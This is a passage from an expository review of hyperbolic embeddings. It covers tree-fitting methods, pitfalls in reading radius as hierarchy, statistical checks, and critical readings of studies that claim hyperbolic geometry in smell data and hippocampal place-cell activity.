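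If δ is 0, TreeRep recovers the tree exactly. Otherwise, each placement can add an error of up to δ, and Sonthalia and Gilbert have no bound on the total error. In their tests, TreeRep was over 10,000 times faster than trained hyperbolic embeddings and usually more accurate. Sarkar's construction can draw TreeRep's tree in the disk.

*From Trees to Continuous Embeddings and Back* (Chami, Gu and colleagues, 2020) introduces HypHC, a method that uses the disk to search for a good tree. It starts from pairwise similarities and tries to minimise a score proposed by Sanjoy Dasgupta. The score multiplies each pair's similarity by the number of leaves under the pair's closest common ancestor, then adds the results. Suppose owl and parrot have similarity 1, as do dog and cat, and all other pairs have 0.1. A tree that groups owl with parrot and dog with cat scores 5.6, while one that groups owl with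 dog and parrot with cat scores 9.2.

HypHC places only the leaves in the disk. It treats the point nearest the origin on the shortest path between two leaves as their common ancestor. This gives a smooth version of the cost, which gradient descent can reduce. HypHC then builds a tree by first merging the leaves whose common ancestor lies furthest from the origin. Perfect optimisation can bring the cost arbitrarily close to the minimum, but gradient descent doesn't guarantee that. HypHC matched or beat the best existing methods.

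Both methods return a tree even for pure noise. With TreeRep, a poor fit is easy to detect by comparing the tree's distances with the original ones. HypHC's objective value means little unless one also runs the method on shuffled similarities for comparison.

### A disk always has a centre and a rim

In Euclidean space, a point's average squared distance to all the points in a dataset equals its squared distance from their mean plus a constant. Points near the mean are therefore closer to the others on average, so a map that preserves distances tends to place them in the middle and points far from the mean near the rim. This happens whether or not the data contain a hierarchy.

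In *CO-SNE*, Guo and colleagues mapped a hyperbolic network's features for 1,000 images of handwritten digits and described the result as having a clear hierarchical structure. But the ten digits don't form a hierarchy, since no digit is a kind of another. A classifier got 61.2% right using the CO-SNE map and 30.2% using HoroPCA's, which is evidence that CO-SNE separated the clusters better but not that they are arranged in a hierarchy.

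*Geometric organization of olfactory descriptor data in the Poincaré disk* (Medbouhi, Taleb and colleagues, 2026) interprets the radius more cautiously. The study used hyperbolic MDS to map 480 descriptions of smells, each with ratings on 15 scales. Descriptions that spread evenly over the scales, and so had high entropy, lay near the centre, with a correlation of −0.77 between entropy and radius. For 4,983 molecules with yes-or-no labels such as "fruity", the correlation was 0.87 with one definition of entropy and −0.88 with another.

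These correlations may have little to do with curvature. Two molecules with k and m labels and none in common are √(k + m) apart, so a molecule with many labels is far from most others and ends up near the rim. A description's entropy is highest when all its ratings are equal and falls as they become more uneven. If the average description is fairly even, low-entropy descriptions will therefore lie far out in a flat map too. Medbouhi and colleagues say they do not intend their map as evidence that the brain represents smells hyperbolically.

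Sometimes the training creates the radial order. *H²em* (2025) shows concepts in concentric rings and attributes the rings to its loss, which enforces a taxonomy. *HyNeuralMap* (2026) places brain scans farther from the center than the images people were viewing, but its training also enforces that order. Such maps confirm that the training worked, but they don't show that the brain or the data had this arrangement beforehand.

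Even when there is a real hierarchy, its root may not be at the centre of the map. In a map of early blood development in mice, Klimovskaia and colleagues found that an earlier study's choice of root contradicted the order of the developmental stages. As a new root, they picked by eye the outermost cell in the earliest stage's cluster, and they moved it to the centre. Distance from the root then matched the stages much better. But they had used the stages to choose the root, so the match is weaker evidence than it looks.

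### Checking a map

The simplest check is to run the same method on random data that keep the original's basic properties. Gim and Lee (2026), in *Network embedding inconsistency isolates structural information beyond density, degrees, and modules*, do this for maps that treat links as springs, measuring how much a network's map varies between runs. Real networks generally give more consistent maps than randomised versions with the same number of links per node, the same modules or the same clustering. The same design would work for hyperbolic maps.

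A flat map used for comparison should be fitted to the same distances, with the same loss, number of coordinates and amount of tuning. Even then, a hyperbolic map with adjustable curvature has an advantage. It can become almost flat by lowering c, so with good training it should never fit noticeably worse. Its lead should therefore be compared with the lead it would have on data generated from the flat map. *Geometric Model Selection for Latent Space Network Models* (2025) develops permutation and bootstrap tests for choosing between geometries. Flat maps with more dimensions are also worth trying, since a hyperbolic win in two dimensions may only show that two flat dimensions are too few.

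The radius should also follow a known depth that played no part in making the map or choosing its root. Embryo age is a good test because researchers can record it independently of the cells' gene activity. *Multiscale hyperbolic embedding reveals hierarchical structure in complex biological systems* instead describes the radius as an effective proxy for developmental pseudotime in *C. elegans*. Pseudotime is an ordering that researchers infer from gene activity, so agreement with it is weaker evidence. Kim and colleagues point out that a correlation between map distance and taxonomy distance is not enough, because directions alone can produce it.

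### How many dimensions?

A good fit in two dimensions might suggest that the data are two-dimensional. *How many dimensions do networks need?* (Allard, 2026) tests this by choosing the dimension that gives the shortest total description of a network, counting the nodes' hyperbolic coordinates and whatever else is needed to specify the links. An extra dimension adds a coordinate for every node, so it is chosen only if it shortens the rest of the description by more than those coordinates add.

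The method recovered the true number of dimensions in artificial networks with more than two, if they had enough nodes. But small real networks should look low-dimensional whatever geometry produced them. This complicates the claim in *Detecting the ultra low dimensionality of real networks* (2021), which infers dimension from counts of triangles, squares and pentagons. A low estimate for a small network may reflect only a lack of data.

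Low-dimensional embeddings are also possible in Euclidean space, where *How Low Can You Go?* exactly reconstructs networks with up to a million nodes from very few dimensions.

### Hidden states of language models

Researchers studying hidden states have so far mostly measured δ, as Yang and colleagues did in their *Hyperbolicity Atlas*, or trained probes on known trees. The HypLoRA study by Yang and colleagues measured the lengths of token embeddings, which doesn't produce a hyperbolic map either. Nobody seems to have published a hyperbolic map of a language model's hidden states, compared it with shuffled data and an equally tuned flat map, and tested it against known depth.

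Such a study could use WordNet nouns of similar frequency, each in many sentences. It would have to handle the few tokens whose vectors are far longer than the rest, or they would determine where the disk's rim lies. TreeRep takes little compute, so it could be run first. If its tree fits hidden-state distances no better than shuffled distances, a hyperbolic disk is unlikely to reveal much.

Even a clear radial order would not be evidence of curvature. In Nava and Wyart's flat co-occurrence theory, the vectors for animal, bird and owl have the same length. But in the seven-concept taxonomy, owl's average distance to the other concepts is 1.90, compared with 1.81 for bird and 1.82 for animal. A map that preserves these distances would tend to place owl further out than bird and animal, even though the model encoded the hierarchy in flat space.

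## Do brains encode smells and places in hyperbolic space?

Making a hyperbolic map means choosing its geometry in advance. Neuroscientists have also tried to infer the geometry from measured similarities, and some report that it is hyperbolic for both smells and places. The points in these spaces are chemicals, smells or neurons, not locations in brain tissue. Two chemicals are close if, for example, they occur together in fruit, and two neurons are close if they fire at about the same time.

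### Counting holes

Such similarities have no natural scale. If one pair of neurons has a correlation of 0.4 and another has 0.2, the first pair is closer, but not necessarily twice as close. Giusti, Pastalkova and colleagues (2015), in *Clique topology reveals intrinsic geometric structure in neural correlations*, therefore devised a test that uses only the order of the pairs:

1. Rank all pairs from the most to the least correlated.
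2. Start with separate points and add links one at a time, in that order.
3. Fill in every clique, which is a group of points that all have links to one another. Three points become a solid triangle, four a solid tetrahedron, and so on.
4. After each link, count the remaining holes. These are loops around an empty area, hollow shells, and their counterparts in higher dimensions.

A Betti curve plots the number of holes of one kind against the share of pairs that are linked. Suppose four neurons each respond to a different corner of a room. Neurons for neighbouring corners have the strongest correlations, so their four links come first and form a loop around a hole. The next link runs along a diagonal and fills the loop with two solid triangles, closing the hole.

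Squaring every correlation, or taking its logarithm, does not change the test's result, because the order stays the same. The test therefore works even if an unknown distortion has changed the distances, as long as it keeps their order. However, the test cannot distinguish two geometries that rank all pairs identically.

To test a candidate geometry, researchers randomly place as many points in it as there are in the data, add noise to the distances between them and compute the Betti curves. They typically repeat this 300 times, and reject the geometry if the measured curves fall outside the simulated range. A high P-value means only that the test did not reject the geometry.

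Exact trees produce no holes. A loop of four points has a hole only if both diagonals are longer than all four sides. The sum of the diagonals would then be strictly the largest of the three sums in the four-point rule, but in a tree the two largest sums are always equal. Larger holes are impossible too. A scarcity of holes therefore suggests tree-like distances, but it doesn't establish a hierarchy, because a star with no levels has no holes either.

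### Smells

The best-known study of smells is a 2018 paper by Yuansheng Zhou, Brian Smith and Tatyana Sharpee, reprinted in full in Zhou's *Hyperbolic geometry in biological systems* (2021). They reasoned that an animal benefits from grouping chemicals that occur together, because it can then use the smell of one as a warning of another that is poisonous. Living things make these chemicals in branching networks of reactions, which suggested a tree-like arrangement. The team treated two chemicals as close if their concentrations were strongly correlated across samples, whether positively or negatively.

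| Source | Chemicals | Samples | P, hyperbolic | P, best Euclidean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strawberries | 78 | 54 | above 0.19 | below 0.003 |
| Tomatoes | 66 | 79 | above 0.21 | below 0.003 |
| Blueberries | 45 | 101 | above 0.25 | below 0.03 |
| Mouse urine | 69 | 50 | above 0.45 | below 0.003 |

The same hyperbolic model fits all four sets. It places points in a thin shell of three-dimensional hyperbolic space, between 6.3 and 7 units from the centre, with 4 to 5% noise in the distances. Hyperbolic shells with more dimensions also fit. The Euclidean models spread points evenly through a cube, and even the best ones, with 8 to 10 dimensions, do not fit.

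The team compared the hyperbolic shell with a cube, which is a weak alternative, and did not test an ordinary sphere. If all the points lie at exactly the same radius, their hyperbolic distances increase with the angle between them, just as on an ordinary sphere, so the two geometries rank all pairs identically. Only the shell's thickness and the noise can distinguish them. The noise matters a great deal because, at radius 7, half of all pairs are between 13.3 and 14 units apart, and 5% noise shifts each of these distances by about 0.7. An ordinary sphere with extra noise for distant pairs might therefore fit just as well.

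They also analysed how people had rated 127 single-chemical smells on 146 descriptions. Euclidean cubes again failed to fit the data, and the best fit was a three-dimensional hyperbolic ball. They argue that this match between natural smells and human perception helps to avoid distortion. However, the ball has a radius of only 1.6 and its points fill the interior. Proportions in hyperbolic space change with size, so a ball of radius 1.6 and a shell of radius 7 don't match in the way their argument requires. When they compared map distances directly with the rated differences between smells, the correlation was only slightly higher in a hyperbolic map (0.83) than in a flat one (0.80).

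Koulakov and Rinberg (2013), in *The structure of human olfactory space*, had already modeled ratings of smells on 146 descriptions without using hyperbolic space. The smells lay near a curved two-dimensional surface in ordinary flat space, and this surface accounted for more than half of the variation in the ratings.

The hyperbolic map has some practical value. The team used strawberries to find a direction in the map that tracks how much people like a fruit, then applied it to tomatoes, where the correlation with people's ratings was 0.34. Stier, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *ALBATROSS*, looked for directions that track four different ratings of strawberries. They found three in a hyperbolic map but only one in a Euclidean map, even though the Euclidean map represented the original distances slightly better.

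None of this evidence comes from neurons. It concerns the chemistry of smells and people's descriptions of them.

### Place cells

The neural evidence comes from the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. A place cell is a neuron there that fires when the animal is in a particular area, the cell's place field. Zhang, Rich and colleagues (2022), in *Hippocampal spatial representations exhibit a hyperbolic geometry that expands with experience*, analysed recordings from the CA1 part of the hippocampus in rats:

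| Environment | Sessions | Active cells |
|---|---|---|
| 48-metre track | 3 | 113 |
| 2.5-metre track | 2 | 77 |
| Square box, 1.8 metres wide | 7 | 274 |

The team treated two neurons as close if they tended to fire within a second of each other. Three-dimensional hyperbolic balls with radii from 10.5 to 15.5 matched the Betti curves, while Euclidean cubes of up to ten dimensions did not. The hyperbolic balls no longer matched after the team shifted each neuron's spikes by a different random delay, which removes the correlations between neurons.

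The proposed explanation is that large place fields contain smaller ones, which gives an approximate tree. Each field is roughly a disk, and in the half-space model a disk in the plane corresponds to a point in three-dimensional hyperbolic space, with the disk's size as its height. This accounts for the three dimensions found in the box. On a track, a field's position takes only one coordinate, so the same argument predicts two dimensions, but three fitted best on the 48-metre track.

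Zhang and colleagues also predict that the number of place fields should fall exponentially with their size. In one rat, 264 fields from 63 cells fit this prediction well. But the derivation assumes that a field's size decreases linearly with its distance from the centre of the hyperbolic space. If size is instead height in the half-space model, evenly spread points on a track would have sizes s with a density proportional to 1/s², so an exponential distribution is weaker evidence for hyperbolic geometry than it seems.

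It is also hard to show that place-field sizes follow an exponential distribution. Other researchers have fitted them with a log-normal distribution, which has far fewer very small fields. Zhang and colleagues show in a simulation that standard methods, which tend to miss the smallest fields, can make an exponential distribution look log-normal. This defends their account, but it also means that the two distributions are hard to tell apart with the available data.

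The sizes had no significant relation to where the cells lay in the recorded tissue.

### Growth with experience

In the box, the fitted radius increased with the logarithm of the time the rat had spent exploring, with a correlation of 0.85. Zhang and colleagues offer a simple mechanism. Suppose a small field forms once the rat has spent a minimum time t₀ inside it. A hyperbolic space of radius R has room for a number of small fields that grows like eᴿ, so filling it takes a total time T of about t₀eᴿ, and

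R = ln(T/t₀).

A larger radius is hard to distinguish from more noise in the Betti curves. Most points in a three-dimensional hyperbolic ball lie close to the edge. Once the radius exceeds a few units, the standard deviation of the distances between random points stays at about 1.2, while the average distance keeps growing, to about 19 at radius 10.5 and 29 at radius 15.5. Zhang and colleagues set the noise at 5% of each distance, or about 0.95 at the smaller radius and 1.45 at the larger one. A larger radius therefore changes the order of the pairs mainly by adding noise. By this calculation, a session that fits radius 15.5 with 5% noise should fit radius 10.5 almost as well with 8%. The apparent growth could then mean that the correlations became noisier relative to their structure.

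The team checked that running speed and active exploration time did not explain the radius's growth in the box. They also warn that short recordings bias the radius estimated from Betti curves, so for the first minutes on the long track they instead calculated it from how quickly the number of fields falls as field size increases. This version of the radius also grew with familiarity, with a correlation of 0.50, and it doesn't depend on the noise setting. Its growth shows that small fields become more common where the rat has spent more time, which can happen without any curvature.

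### Efficient coding

Zhang and colleagues simulated populations of place cells and computed their Fisher information, which measures how precisely another part of the brain could determine the rat's position from the firing rates. Exponentially distributed field sizes gave more information than uniform sizes with the same mean, or log-normal sizes with the same mean and variance. The hyperbolic radius that gave the most information grew with the logarithm of the number of neurons. When extrapolated to the number of active cells in a rat's CA1, this radius matched the one measured in the box.

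The simulated rat lives in a flat square, so the benefit comes from the mixture of field shapes and sizes, and may not require a hierarchy of sizes. For round fields in two dimensions, away from the walls, each neuron contributes the same average information whatever the size of its field, because a smaller field has steeper edges but covers less ground, and the two effects cancel exactly. But the simulation draws each field's two widths independently, and with exponential sizes this makes many fields long and thin. These fields give very precise information across their narrow side. Repeating the simulation with round fields would show how much of the advantage remains.

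In the real recordings, decoding error fell faster with each additional spike in sessions with a larger fitted radius (a correlation of 0.70). This gives some support for a link between radius and accuracy, but the radius and the rate at which error fell both increased with experience, so it doesn't show that one causes the other.

### Few holes without curvature

Holes can be scarce for reasons unrelated to curvature. Suppose all neurons follow one shared signal, some strongly and others weakly. The correlation between two neurons is then the product of their strengths. A logarithm turns this product into a sum, just as the distance between two tips of a star graph is the sum of their distances from the center, so no holes appear.

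Caputi, Pidnebesna and Hlinka (2025) show a related effect with groups of similar signals in *Integral Betti signatures of brain, climate and financial networks*. They copied a few random signals until they had 90 and added a little noise to each copy, so the copies of each signal formed a group. The Betti curves looked Euclidean with one group, hyperbolic with two to about five, and spherical and finally random with more. Real brain scans, temperature records and share prices all fell between the Euclidean and hyperbolic models, but each dataset could contain a few large groups.

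In their own reference model, hyperbolic points produced almost no holes at radius 0.01, where hyperbolic space is practically flat. Curvature can't explain the scarcity, so the cause must be how they distributed the points.

Caputi and colleagues also found that correlations between 90 series of pure noise, each 400 measurements long, have the Betti curves of points on a sphere, because a correlation is the cosine of an angle between two vectors. Only much longer series gave the curves of a random table. This is another reason to include spheres among the geometries compared when there are only 50 to 101 samples, as with the smells.

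For place cells, the most useful alternative model to test would be a simulated population with a broad range of field sizes in a flat room. Researchers could compute its correlations in the same way as for real neurons and check whether the Betti curves match. Zhang and colleagues instead compared the recordings with points in abstract spaces.

Some of these patterns may not require navigation. In *Pairwise correlation graphs from hippocampal population activity*, Curto, Giusti and colleagues (2013) found similar clique structure while rats explored, ran in a wheel and slept. Even with random input, the structure also emerged in a simulated network that strengthened connections between neurons active at the same time. In the experiments in *Reconceiving the hippocampal map as a topological template*, place fields kept their order when the route changed shape, which suggests that place cells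 preserve which places connect to which, not the distances between them.

### Replications and newer data

Stier and colleagues reduced the computation the test requires by computing Betti curves for many small random samples. Their method reproduced the rejection of Euclidean space for strawberries. For hippocampal recordings from a 1.5-metre box, they report only that a geometric model beat a shuffled one, which doesn't test curvature. They also applied the method to brain scans of ten people. Of 392 brain regions, 353 were consistent with hyperbolic space and 166 with Euclidean space. The hyperbolic model had an advantage because it had two extra adjustable settings, an inner and an outer radius. They state that Betti curves alone can't establish a geometry, and ask for a theoretical reason and a practical benefit as well.

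In *Revealing Hierarchical Structure in Hippocampal Spatial Representation*, Kagel and Sharpee confirm the CA1 result with a different method, a Bayesian form of hyperbolic multidimensional scaling. Sharpee also co-authored the original study, so this is not an independent replication.

For gene expression, Zhou built a flat map and a hyperbolic map from the order of the distances, then plotted each map's distances against the original ones. The geometry that gives a straight line is the better fit. By this test, data from five sources were hyperbolic, with the largest radius for human cells and the smallest for mouse embryos. Unlike Betti curves, the test depends on the scale of the original distances. If the measurements compress long distances, flat data will bend the line in the same direction as hyperbolic data.

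Zhou, O'Connell and colleagues (2024), in *Low-dimensional olfactory signatures of fruit ripening and fermentation*, applied the same test with fruit samples as the points instead of chemicals. They obtained radii of 2.11 for ripening strawberries and 2.77 for five fermenting fruits. A two-dimensional hyperbolic map accounted for 90.8% of the variation in distances between strawberries, compared with 79.7% for ordinary principal component analysis. One of the paper's public reviewers objects that 79.7% is already very good, so a Euclidean description remains an option. The two maps also come from different methods, so the gap between these percentages does not measure the effect of curvature.

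Wu, Hung and colleagues present a theory of place cells in *Hyperbolic Neural Population Geometry Benefits Computation* (2026). They start with a flat environment and place fields whose widths follow an exponential distribution. Their main measure of the distance between two places is the negative logarithm of the overlap between the neural responses there, plus a constant, and they show that these distances are tree-like in a statistical sense. They also build an artificial memory in hyperbolic space that stores more patterns than leading models, with the clearest gains in low dimensions.

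But if the fields are scattered evenly, the average overlap depends only on the distance between the two places and falls steadily as that distance grows. The new distances therefore rank pairs of places exactly as ordinary distances do, and Betti curves for the places would match those of flat space. A rough calculation suggests that for places many field widths apart, the new distance grows as the two-thirds power of the physical distance. The corners of a square would then have a relative delta of 0.41, compared with 0.586 for ordinary distances and 0 for a tree.
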